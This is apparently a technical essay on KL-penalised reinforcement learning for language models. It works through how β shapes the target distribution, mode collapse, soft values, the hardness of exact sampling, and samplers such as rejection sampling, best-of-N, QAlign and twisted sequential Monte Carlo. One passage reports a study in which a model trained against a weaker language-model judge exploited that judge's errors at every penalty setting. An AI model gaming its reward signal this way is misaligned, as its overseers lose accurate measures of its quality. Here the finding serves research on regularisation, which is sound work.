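The identity with two KLs accounts for the square-root pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained, at least when rewards under the prior are normally distributed. Reweighting by exp(r/β) then raises the average reward by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. Both KLs equal σ²/2β², so

gain = β × 2 × σ²/2β² = σ²/β = σ√(2KL)

Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the KL.

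With other reward distributions, the law is accurate when β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, and becomes less accurate as β decreases. In the three-response example, σ is 0.735. At β = 10, the law predicts a gain of 0.057 and the true gain is 0.059. At β = 2 the figures are 0.35 and 0.41, and at β = 0.5 they are 1.60 and 2.34. The law underestimates the gain here because the prior rarely gives the best response, so the rewards have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution would.

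A model in the middle of training, as in Bai and colleagues' measurements, usually gets a reward below the curve, but a similar argument may still apply. Suppose a fixed share s of the model's KL goes into raising the reward and the rest into changes that don't affect it. With normal rewards, the gain is at most σ√(2s × KL), which is also a square-root curve, but flatter. I am only guessing that s stays roughly constant in real runs, but normal rewards are a plausible assumption because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined gave roughly normal scores.

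### What β people use

Recent experiments mostly use a β of 0.1 or less. A typical value with automatic checkers is 0.04, which the original GRPO work on mathematics used. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* treats β = 1 as a stress test. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* compares algorithms using values from 0.00001 to 0.1 for GRPO and from 0.001 to 0.05 for PPO. These figures come from research papers, and the leading companies may use others.

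In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Lower values of β gave higher scores. The pass-rate formula explains part of this. For a question the prior answers correctly half the time, the target passes 73% of the time at β = 1, 97% at β = 0.3 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. A model trained at β = 1 should therefore do worse even if training works perfectly. Any difference between 0.1 and 0.05 must come from how training proceeds, because the two targets are almost the same.

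Dymetman reports that developers who drop the penalty altogether argue that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning, where a model may have to move far from its starting point. Setting β to zero is different from letting it approach zero, because the filtered model scores higher on the training objective than every other model that always passes when β is positive, but all of these models score the same when β is zero.

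A very small β leaves the filtered model with only a slight advantage over a model that always repeats one correct answer. If the prior passes 10% of the time and gives that answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the filtered model is 2.3 nats from the prior and the repetitive model is 46 nats away. At β = 0.04, their penalties differ by 1.75, which is more than the range of the reward. At β = 0.001, they differ by only 0.044, so the repetitive model scores higher on J than a varied model that passes 95% of the time. Lowering β from 0.04 to 0.001 therefore hardly moves the target, but it greatly reduces the penalty for losing the prior's variety.

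Another reason to keep a small penalty is that it can stabilise training. In large training runs, the model often learns from responses that an earlier version of it wrote, because waiting for fresh ones is slow. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty with β = 0.005 could stabilise such runs when they were otherwise unstable.

The penalty is less reliable as protection against a bad reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model against a language-model judge with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed that the model exploited the weaker judge's errors to a similar degree at every setting. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' findings, but all of these penalties are weak unless the judge's scores span a narrow range. At β = 0.1, the largest setting, one extra unit of reward offsets the penalty for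 10 nats of KL divergence. The experiment doesn't show whether a much larger β would have helped, though the model would then have learned less from the judge.

Two training runs with the same target distribution can also produce different models. In theory, resetting the reference model after each round only lowers the effective β, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets worked better than a low β from the start, and that lowering β on a matching schedule did not reproduce the benefit. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model near a region where the reward model has proved accurate. If so, β and the choice of reference affect the course of training as well as its target.

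The β set in training code may not match the β in the formula for the target. Training programs estimate the KL from samples, and Shah and colleagues show that a correct estimate of the KL can still move the model in the wrong direction. In one common setup, the penalty has zero average effect on the update, so the model trains as if β were zero, with added noise. GRPO's usual setup trains stably but follows a different divergence, the forward KL at each token. Subtracting the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities from the reward gives the intended average update when the samples come from the current model. At β = 0.05, this method beat GRPO's usual setup by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for one model, and by 16% and 4% for the other.

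### Low β and the loss of variety

Trained models often give less varied answers than their priors. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., ICLR 2026) attributes this to the target, rather than to the usual explanations of poor exploration and imperfect optimisation. It argues that common settings tend to specify a target with nearly all its probability in a single high-reward region, or mode, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce a collapsed model.

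When two responses are equally likely under the prior, a small β turns a small difference in reward into a huge difference in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When two responses have equal rewards, their odds are the same as under the prior at every β, so lowering β doesn't make a correct answer that is rare under the prior any more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

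The first reason is convincing for graded rewards. No learned reward is accurate enough for a gap of 0.1 to justify a factor of 10⁴³, and at that β, noise would largely determine which response gets most of the target's probability. At β = 0.05 the same gap gives a factor of only 7.4. A 0-or-1 checker never produces a gap of 0.1, so the very small values of β common with checkers do not cause this problem.

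The second reason shows that the target inherits the prior's narrowness, not that the target is narrower than the prior. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a model with 3 billion parameters for a random whole number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the prior favoured. Because the rewards were equal, the target keeps the prior's odds. If those odds were 15 to 1, 2 would still appear about 6% of the time, and a run that gave only 2 would not match the target. So training probably missed the target, and the target's design cannot fully explain why the runs settled on one answer.

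Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer another explanation that fits this result better. Training on expected reward changes each response's score inside the network in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. If two answers are equally good, the more common one therefore gains faster. In the three-response example, if B and C both earn 1 and A earns 0, following the exact gradient of expected reward with no penalty raises the odds of B to C from 5:1 to about 19:1 by the time 90% of responses earn 1, and to about 60:1 at 99%.

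Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation. With a KL penalty, the best model in this example has B and C at 5 to 1, and exact training would eventually return there. But the pull back is proportional to β, so at β = 0.001 it may be far too slow to matter in a run of ordinary length. (A network that cannot represent the target may collapse for a further reason.)

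Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every response keeps a probability above zero. At β = 0.1, response A in the original example has a target probability of about 10⁻¹², which satisfies the theorem even though users would almost never see A.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward. They set a threshold for a good response and use the good response with the highest prior probability as an anchor. Every other good response then receives the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's prior probability to its own. This offsets the differences in prior probability, so all good responses become equally likely. With a threshold of 1 in the three-response example, B is the anchor, and at β = 0.1 the reward for C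 becomes 1 + 0.1 × log 5, or 1.16. The target then produces B and C half the time each, whereas with the original rewards it would produce C almost always.

In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with the altered reward produced both numbers about equally often. The benefit was smaller on open-ended questions. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard algorithms and 4.1 to 4.6 for the altered reward, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

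The method treats all responses above the threshold as equally good, so it discards C's advantage of 2 units over B. It also no longer uses the prior to favor natural text among the responses that pass. Strange strings far outnumber natural ones at long lengths, so for long answers the method has the same weakness as an entropy bonus. It therefore suits short answers with a strict checker better than prose scored by a reward model.

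## Why exact sampling is out of reach

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens, and Z has one term for each. A computer that had added a billion terms a second since the Big Bang would have added about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. Wang and colleagues could compute the target exactly in their experiment with science questions because they allowed only five possible answers, each a single token.

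A sum with many terms can still be easy to compute. We know without adding them that the prior's probabilities for those 10²⁵⁰⁰ responses sum to one, because each next-token distribution sums to one by construction. If the reward depended only on the first token, we could group the responses by first token, and Z would have 100,000 terms. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) describes a case in which responses are strings of zeros and ones, the prior makes all strings equally likely, and the reward is the share of ones. For strings of 500 digits and β = 1/500, the weight of a response is e raised to the number of ones. This weight is a product with one factor per digit, so Z is ((1 + e)/2)⁵⁰⁰, even though the sum has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ terms. Under the target, each digit is independently a one with probability 73%.

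Rewards for real text don't split up like this. For example, whether a calculation is right depends on how its steps fit together. The prior's probability for each token also depends on all the tokens before it.

### The soft value and the next-token rule

Z is a single number per prompt, and it cancels when two responses are compared. Knowing it would help little with sampling, because it would give the exact target probability of any given response but would not produce one. A language model writes one token at a time. Choosing the first token with the right probability requires summing the target probabilities of all the responses that begin with each candidate token, and there are 10²⁴⁹⁵ of these per candidate. Each later token requires a new set of sums.

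The soft value expresses each of these sums as one number on the scale of the reward. For a partial response s, it is

V(x, s) = β log(average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the prior's completions y of s)

The soft value of a finished response is its reward, because there are no continuations left to average over. For an empty response, it is β log Z, the break-even reward.

The exact next-token rule follows from this definition. Leaving out x, the target's probability of beginning with s is the sum, over all responses y that begin with s, of π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Each π0(y) is the prior's probability of beginning with s, written π0(s), times its probability of completing s in that particular way. Taking π0(s) outside the sum leaves the average weight of the prior's completions, which is exp(V(s)/β) by definition:

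π*(s) = π0(s) exp(V(s)/β) / Z

The same formula holds for s followed by one more token a. Dividing the formula for sa by the formula for s cancels Z:

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) × exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β)

This has the same form as the target itself, with the soft value in place of the reward and exp(V(s)/β) in place of Z.

Sampling from the target would be easy with exact soft values. A 500-token response would need at most 50 million of them, one for each vocabulary token at each position. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) point out in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that the number of steps would grow only in proportion to the response's length. Computing the soft values is the hard part. One can work backwards from the rewards of finished responses, averaging over one token at a time, but in general that means visiting every possible response.

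### A two-token example

Suppose responses have two tokens, each either A or B, and the prior makes all four responses equally likely. BB has a reward of 2, the others have 0, and β is 1.

| Response | Prior | Reward | Weight | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.096 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.096 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.096 |
| BB | 0.25 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.711 |

After a first token of A, every completion has weight 1, so the average weight is 1 and the soft value is 0. After a first token of B, the average weight is (1 + 7.39)/2 = 4.19, so the soft value is log 4.19, or 1.43. The prior gives A and B equal probability, so the correct probability of starting with B is 4.19/(1 + 4.19), or about 0.81. The probability of a second B is then 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.71 for BB, as in the table.

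Exponentiating the average reward instead of averaging the exponentials underestimates the chance of starting with B. The average reward after B is 1, which gives a chance of e/(1 + e), or 0.73. But that average is taken under the prior, where the second token is B only half the time. Under the target, the second token is B 88% of the time, so the average reward is 1.76. Subtracting the KL divergence of 0.33 nats gives the soft value, 1.43.

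Weighting by the average reward was correct for the agent choosing between a gamble and a guaranteed reward, because the agent couldn't control the gamble's outcome. Here the remaining randomness is in the model's own later tokens, which the target also reweights.

The shortcut gets much worse when good completions are rare. Suppose responses have ten tokens, and the reward is 10 if every token is B and 0 otherwise. The correct chance of starting with B is 98%. But the average reward after a first B is only 10/512, so the shortcut gives 50.5%, barely favoring B even though no response that starts with A earns a reward.

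### Sampling as a way of solving puzzles

For some rewards, finding the exact soft values means solving problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Take a logical formula such as

(a or not b or c) and (a or not d)

which Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, use as an illustration. A response assigns true or false to each of the four variables, the prior makes all 16 assignments equally likely, and the reward is 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 otherwise. The formula is true for 11 assignments. If a is true, all eight choices for the other variables work, and if a is false, only three do. At small β, the correct chance of making a true is therefore 8/11. To choose the first token correctly, one has to know how many solutions lie down each branch.

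For a formula with n variables and k solutions, the partition function is

Z = 1 + (k/2ⁿ)(exp(1/β) − 1)

so anyone who can calculate Z exactly can solve for k. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any, and deciding that is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, but no known method finds them efficiently in every case.

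At small β, an exact sampler would have to find a solution, even though it doesn't have to calculate Z. If exp(1/β) = 2ⁿ, a single solution among the 2ⁿ assignments has just over half of the target's probability. For 100 variables this happens at β = 0.0144, which is within the range researchers use with automatic checkers. If there was a solution, a few exact draws would almost certainly include it. An exact sampler that ran in a reasonable time for every formula would therefore be a fast method for solving satisfiability, and most computer scientists think no fast method exists.

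The prior in this argument is the simplest one possible and the reward takes almost no time to calculate, so the difficulty lies only in sampling from the prior reweighted by exp(r/β). With a proof checker as the reward, an exact sampler at small β could prove any statement that has a proof the prior could produce, however unlikely that proof is under the prior.

Conversely, someone with a sampler for the target that can continue any partial response could use it to estimate Z. For any response y, they could estimate π*(y) by counting how often the sampler chose each token of y in turn, then compute Z = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)/π*(y). Golowich and colleagues trace this equivalence between sampling and approximate counting to work by Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani in 1986. It holds for problems that break down into smaller problems of the same kind, as text does when each partial response becomes a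 new prompt.

This argument concerns the worst case. Most prompts don't encode hard logic problems, and a reward for politeness probably doesn't create a comparable difficulty. But people also ask language models to find proofs, schedules and working programs, and hard cases are more likely in those tasks.

### Limits on what a network can represent

Lin and colleagues show that, for some targets, training cannot do the hard calculation in advance and store the result in the network's weights so that the model can then generate text at the usual speed. Their result covers standard autoregressive models, which spend a limited amount of computation on each next-token probability and whose number of parameters grows at most polynomially with the length of the text (like some fixed power of the length). It holds no matter how much data or computing power is used to find those parameters.

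In the construction used by Lin and colleagues, each string is a formula followed by an assignment that makes it true. Such a string is quick to check and score, but predicting its next token can be hard. For any formula F and a new variable t, the formula "F or not t" always has a solution with t false, and it has one with t true exactly when F is satisfiable. If the assignment begins with t, the probability that its first token makes t true is above zero exactly when F is satisfiable. A model with the correct next-token probabilities would therefore decide satisfiability in one step. Lin and colleagues conclude that the size of its parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial, on the widely held assumption that no polynomial amount of stored advice makes satisfiability easy.

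Lin and colleagues also prove a version in which every string has a positive probability, as it does in real language models. Even then, no model of this kind can get all the next-token probabilities right to within a constant factor, however large.

The target belongs to this class of distributions, because the prior and the reward are enough to compute a response's probability up to the factor Z. Lin and colleagues trained models of the same form, multiplying a pretrained model's probability by the exponential of a learned score. In every setting they tried, these models predicted held-out text slightly but significantly better than the pretrained model alone. A network trained with a KL penalty may therefore fall short of its target because no setting of its weights can match that target, in which case longer training would not help.

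One way around the limit is to let the model write hidden text before its visible output. The probability of the visible text is then a sum over all possible hidden texts, which can be intractable even though each token takes little computation to generate. Lin and colleagues prove that such models can cover sets of strings that standard models cannot. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, have this form. But in the proof the hidden text comes before everything else, so a model could choose an assignment there and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. This doesn't help when a user supplies the formula. The model would then have to search for the solution in the hidden text, and keeping the chain of thought to a reasonable length limits the computation available for that search.

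These results describe what happens as text length grows without limit. For any fixed length, a large enough network could store the answers, so the results don't show that a particular model with a particular reward is far from being able to represent its target.

### Rejection sampling

Papers often give a short explanation of why one cannot sample from the target. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, for example, write that the normalising constant is generally intractable, "so direct sampling from π_β is not available", where π_β is their name for the target. This is true of writing the response directly, token by token. As a general explanation it is misleading, because there is a simple method that samples exactly from the target without using Z. It requires only a known upper bound r_max on the reward:

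1. Draw a complete response y from the prior.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β).
3. If it is rejected, discard it and start again.

This is rejection sampling, and it carries out the imaginary procedure that made the target a posterior. A draw is accepted with probability Z exp(−r_max/β), so the expected number of draws per accepted response is

exp(r_max/β) / Z

Z determines how long the method takes, but you can run the method without knowing Z. You can also estimate Z from the acceptance rate. In the three-response example at β = 1, multiplying the acceptance rate of 11.9% by e³ gives Z = 2.38.

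| β | Z | Expected draws | Expected draws if the bound is 5 instead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 2.38 | 8.4 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 970 |
| 0.25 | 8,152 | 20.0 | 59,500 |

As β falls, Z grows without limit, but the expected number of draws levels off at 20 because the best response has probability 1/20 under the prior. If the bound on the reward is loose, sampling takes many more draws at small β.

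If r_max is the highest reward the prior's responses can get, the expected number of draws equals the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of π*(y|x) to π0(y|x). For response C at β = 1, that ratio is 0.421/0.05, or 8.4. The expected number of draws doesn't depend on how many responses are possible. For a yes/no check, the coverage coefficient is the target's pass rate divided by the prior's. A prior that passes 10% of the time needs ten draws on average per sample from the filtered model, whether its responses have 5 tokens or 5,000. The Paris task needs 2,000 draws per sample on average.

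The obstacle is therefore the mismatch between prior and target. If the three rewards are reversed, so that A gets 3 and C gets 0, the expected number of draws at β = 1 falls from 8.4 to 1.4, because the best response already has a high probability under the prior. Phan and colleagues made a similar comparison with eight possible outputs, keeping the prior and the range of rewards fixed and changing only which outputs got the high rewards. The target's KL divergence from the prior stayed fairly small when those outputs were already likely under the prior, and was substantially larger when they were rare.

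Responses can also be drawn from a distribution q other than the prior. The acceptance probability is then proportional to π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)/q(y), and the average number of draws per accepted response is the largest ratio of the target probability to q(y). Drawing A, B and C with equal probability would reduce the average in the original example from 8.4 draws to about 1.3. For real text, equal probabilities would produce gibberish, so a good q has to be another language model, and the largest ratio over all possible strings is hard to be sure of.

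### When the cost is affordable

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) note in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that the coverage coefficient is at most exp(R/β) if rewards lie between 0 and R. For rewards between 0 and 1, this limits the average number of draws to 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 7 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.04. Exact sampling is therefore practical when β is large relative to R, even for a large model and long responses. If the reward is a yes/no check, the average number of draws also cannot exceed one over the prior's pass rate, even at small β.

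The coverage coefficient is at least exp(KL(π*‖π0)), because the KL divergence is an average of log(π*/π0) and an average cannot exceed the largest value. A divergence of 10 nats therefore requires at least 22,000 draws. Length usually matters in practice because the divergence adds up over tokens. If the target differs from the prior by 0.1 nats per token, a modest change of style, a 500-token response has a divergence of 50 nats and requires at least 5 × 10²¹ draws.

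Foster and colleagues describe a version of the method for developers who have no upper bound on the reward. It estimates Z from a batch of the prior's responses and uses the estimate to set the acceptance probabilities. It requires a bound on the coverage coefficient instead of the reward, and it has a small chance of failing and returning an ordinary draw from the prior. In the three-response example at β = 1, with a 1% chance of failure, their guarantee requires about 810 draws to estimate Z and then about 34 more to get a sample. A developer who knows that the highest reward is 3 needs only 8.4 draws.

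### Can a cleverer method avoid the cost?

Rejection sampling is crude because it makes no use of the responses it rejects. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general if it can only draw responses from the prior and look up their rewards. Their construction uses a uniform prior over strings of zeros and ones. For any number C up to the number of strings, they set β to 1/log C, so that a reward of 1 has weight C. They then give a reward of 1 to a random set containing a fraction 10/C of the strings, and 0 to the rest.

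If C is one million, one string in 100,000 earns a reward, β is 0.072 and Z is about 11. The target produces a rewarded string 91% of the time, whereas the prior almost never does. A method that looks up 25,000 rewards has at most a 25% chance of finding even one rewarded string. If it finds none, the rewards it has looked up are the same as in a problem where every reward is 0 and the correct behaviour is to sample from the prior. Its output distribution must therefore be far from the correct one on at least one of the two problems. Rejection sampling would need about 91,000 draws. In general, any method needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to C to give every set of responses a probability within 25 percentage points of the target's on all problems with a coverage coefficient up to C.

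This bound doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it treats the model and the reward as black boxes. A real developer can read the prompt, inspect the network and use what people know about the task. If the instructions said which strings earn a reward, nobody would have to search for them. The satisfiability argument avoids this objection because the whole formula is visible and the problem still appears to be hard, though nobody has proved that it is.

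Foster and colleagues prove a related bound for a learner who doesn't know the reward function and pays for each reward separately. The learner works with a family of models, each of which reweights the prior by the exponential of a weighted sum of d features of the response, divided by β. The target is one of them. The learner may draw samples from any model in the family, which is far more help than most developers have, but sees a response's features only after drawing it. With rewards that differ by at most 1, the learner must either look up the rewards of at least an eighth of all responses or draw a number of samples of the order of

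min(exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C)

where C is the largest coverage coefficient the problem allows. The proof hides a single valuable response. The other models in the family are of no use unless their feature weights point in nearly the right direction, and a space with many dimensions has too many directions to try. The alternative is to keep drawing from the prior until the hidden response turns up, which takes about C draws.

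The other two terms limit how much this shows. At β = 0.1 with 1,000 features, both are about 148, so the theorem's lower bound is at most some multiple of 148 samples, even if the coverage coefficient is 20,000. At β = 0.04 with 16,000 features, that figure is about 270,000. Real networks may also have structure that this family lacks. Within this framework, the theorem does establish that poor coverage increases the computation needed, even for a learner that uses reward labels very efficiently. Earlier algorithms needed few labels regardless of coverage, but nobody knew how to run them in a reasonable time.

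### What information about partial responses changes

Both bounds apply to methods that evaluate only complete responses. Soft values provide information earlier, which can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the prior picks each letter at random from a, b and c, and a response passes if it contains no c. For 100 letters, the pass rate is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, so rejecting whole responses would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ draws per sample. The soft values show at each step that a and b are equally good and that any response containing c will fail. Rejecting one letter at a time takes an average of 1.5 draws per letter, or 150 for the whole response.

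For the same mismatch, rejecting whole responses multiplies together the expected number of tries for each of the 100 letters, while rejecting one letter at a time only adds them.

In this example the soft values are clear from the rule. For most rewards they have to be estimated, and the obvious way is to sample many completions of the partial response from the prior and average their weights. This method runs into the coverage problem again. If one in a million completions of a half-finished proof is correct, a thousand samples will almost certainly all fail, and the estimate will be the same as for a half-finished proof that cannot be completed. Practical samplers therefore use approximate soft values, often from a second network. Training methods avoid calculating Z by cancelling it between responses or learning an estimate of it.

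## Approximating the target while generating text

Unlike rejection sampling, most practical samplers use a fixed amount of computation and only approximate the target. The simplest use only finished responses sampled from the prior and their rewards, while others also use scores for unfinished responses.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. To see what this does to the probabilities, suppose that there are no ties, that each response is individually rare, and that a share u of the prior's responses score below y. For y to win, the other N − 1 draws must all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Since y could be any of the N draws, best-of-N multiplies its prior probability by N u^(N−1). The KL divergence from the prior is the average log of this factor over the winners. The average of log u for a winner is −1/N, so

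KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Several papers treated the formula as exact, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points to later proofs that it is only an upper bound. The true figure is smaller when the same response can turn up twice, as in the three-response example:

| N | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the prior | Formula |
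|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.574 | 0.186 | 1.13 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.570 | 0.401 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.077 | 0.923 | 2.85 | 2.60 | 2.93 |

No value of β reproduces the row for N = 10. The target at β = 1 produces C about as often, but it splits the remaining probability almost evenly between A and B, while best-of-10 nearly eliminates A. Best-of-10 also has a lower average reward than the target with the same KL (β of about 0.78), at 1.77 instead of 2.02. The mismatch arises because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards. If C's reward were 30 instead of 3, the best-of-N probabilities in the table would be the same.

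The match is exact for one distribution of rewards, in which the gap between a response's reward and the maximum is exponentially distributed under the prior with mean s. Then u is exp(−gap/s), and the factor N u^(N−1) is proportional to exp(r/β) with β = s/(N − 1).

When rewards are normally distributed, best-of-N approximates the target well. Best-of-100 raises the average reward by 2.51 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 3.62 nats from the prior, and the target at the same KL would raise it by 2.69. This closeness probably explains much of the method's success in practice. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) derives the β to which best-of-N roughly corresponds in this case. It is 0.42σ for N = 100 and 0.27σ for N = 10,000, so drawing a hundred times as many candidates lowers the effective β by only about a third. Wang and colleagues also describe Best-of-Poisson, which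 draws a random number of candidates and closely approximates the target when rewards are uniformly distributed under the prior.

Faria and Smith stress that best-of-N has no fixed target. Increasing N moves the output towards whatever the reward model scores highest. If one in 1,000 responses from the prior is bad but the reward model scores it above all the others, best-of-10 returns such a response about 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always.

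Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical value. Their alternative uses rejection sampling with a χ² penalty in place of the KL penalty. Under that penalty, a response's weight grows linearly with its reward above a threshold, instead of exponentially, so a large overestimate does less damage. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the alternative's did not fall. However, the alternative samples from a different distribution than the target π*.

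### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N also draws N responses, but picks response i with probability exp(rᵢ/β)/Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β). With N = 1, it samples from the prior. As N grows with β fixed, its output distribution approaches π*, and as β goes to zero with N fixed, it becomes best-of-N.

Suppose N = 4 and β = 1 in the three-response example, and the draws are A, B, A and C. Their weights are 1, 2.72, 1 and 20.09, which add up to 24.80. The method returns C with probability 81%, B with 11% and A with 8%. But 81% of the time, four draws don't include C, so the method cannot return it. Averaged over all possible draws, soft best-of-4 gives A 49% of the time, B 36% and C 15%. With N = 100, the share of C is about 40%, close to the target's 42%.

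*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

KL(π*‖soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + CV²/N)

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights exp(r/β) under the prior, divided by their mean. In the example CV² is 3.0, so 30 draws guarantee an error below 0.1 nats. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper also gives a bound of sinh²(1/(2β))/N, which needs no knowledge of the weights. It guarantees the same accuracy with 3 draws at β = 1 but requires about 55,000 at β = 0.1. A yes/no check can be much easier. If the prior passes 10% of the time, CV² is never above 9, so 90 draws are enough at any β.

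In the paper's two-response example, the error appears to shrink faster than 1/N, although the paper also argues that this cannot happen in general. With equal prior probabilities, rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 1, I get a KL of 0.0066 nats for N = 4 and 0.0015 nats for N = 8. Doubling N reduces the error by a factor of more than four, so the guarantee is probably pessimistic.

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) find that the random choice reduces over-optimisation compared with best-of-N, especially when the proxy reward is poor. The random choice can't correct errors in the target itself. Wang and colleagues extend the method to tempered priors by adding (α − 1) log π0(y|x) to r/β before choosing.

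### Markov chain sampling

Both methods start every response from scratch. A Markov chain sampler keeps a current response and repeatedly revises it. Faria and Smith's version, QAlign, repeats three steps:

1. Pick a position in the current response y at random.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the prior write a new ending, which gives a new response y′.
3. Accept y′ with probability exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × (length of y)/(length of y′), or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Otherwise keep y.

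The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. With q(y′|y) for the probability of proposing y′ from y, the algorithm accepts with probability equal to the following ratio, capped at 1:

[π*(y′) q(y|y′)] / [π*(y) q(y′|y)]

Both target probabilities share the denominator Z, which cancels. That leaves the two prior probabilities, the exponential of the reward difference and the two proposal probabilities. Since y and y′ share their opening, π0(y′)/π0(y) is the probability of the new ending divided by that of the old one. The proposal probabilities contribute the inverse of this ratio, so the ending probabilities cancel too. The response lengths remain because the chance of picking any given position is one over the response's length.

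QAlign therefore needs neither Z nor the prior's probabilities. It works with any model that can continue a response from a given opening, including one available only through an API.

In the three-response example, every proposal is a fresh draw from the prior. At β = 1, a chain that has reached the target distribution moves from A to C on 0.294 × 0.05, or 1.5%, of its steps, and from C to A on 0.421 × 0.70 × e⁻³, also 1.5%. Moves in opposite directions balance like this for every pair of responses, so the distribution stays the same.

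Getting there can take a long time, however. A chain that starts at A takes 20 steps on average to reach C, then stays there for about 15. Revising endings helps when the reward rises gradually as a response improves. With a yes/no check, the reward provides no guidance until some ending passes.

Faria and Smith tested QAlign on a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, with 1,024 responses per question. They took the most common answer in the chain, or the response most similar to the others when a task had no short answer. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was as follows:

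| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5% |
| Vote weighted by exp(r/β) | 59.2% |
| Plain majority vote | 62.3% |
| Majority vote, model also trained on preferences | 65.6% |
| QAlign | 67.1% |

The comparison with best-of-N is a little unfair because only QAlign uses a vote. The weighted vote is a better comparison, since it approximates the same posterior using independent draws from the prior. QAlign's lead over the preference-trained model comes from two of the five benchmarks, and QAlign is slightly behind on the other three. Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain would accept about half its proposals, which makes the chain move well but is an odd way to decide how much weight to give the reward.

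### Sequential Monte Carlo

Other samplers score an unfinished response s by estimating its soft value V(s), or equivalently W(s) = exp(V(s)/β), the average weight of the prior's completions of s. For the filtered model, the corresponding quantity is the probability that the prior will finish s correctly, which process reward models for mathematics are designed to estimate.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use an estimate Ŵ of this quantity, which they call a twist function. Their sampler develops K partial responses, or particles, side by side. At each position it does the following:

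1. Extend: the prior adds a token to each particle.
2. Weight: each particle gets the weight Ŵ(after)/Ŵ(before). At the last token, the true exp(r/β) replaces the estimate in the numerator.
3. Resample: the sampler draws K particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights. It copies promising ones and drops poor ones.

At the end, it picks one finished response in proportion to the final weights.

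In the two-token example, BB has a reward of 2 and the other responses have 0. At β = 1, W is 1 after a first token of A and 4.19 after B. If four particles start with A, A, B and B, resampling makes an average of 0.4 copies of each A and 1.6 of each B. A particle that then becomes BB has a final weight of 7.39/4.19, or 1.76, and one that becomes BA has a final weight of 1/4.19, or 0.24.

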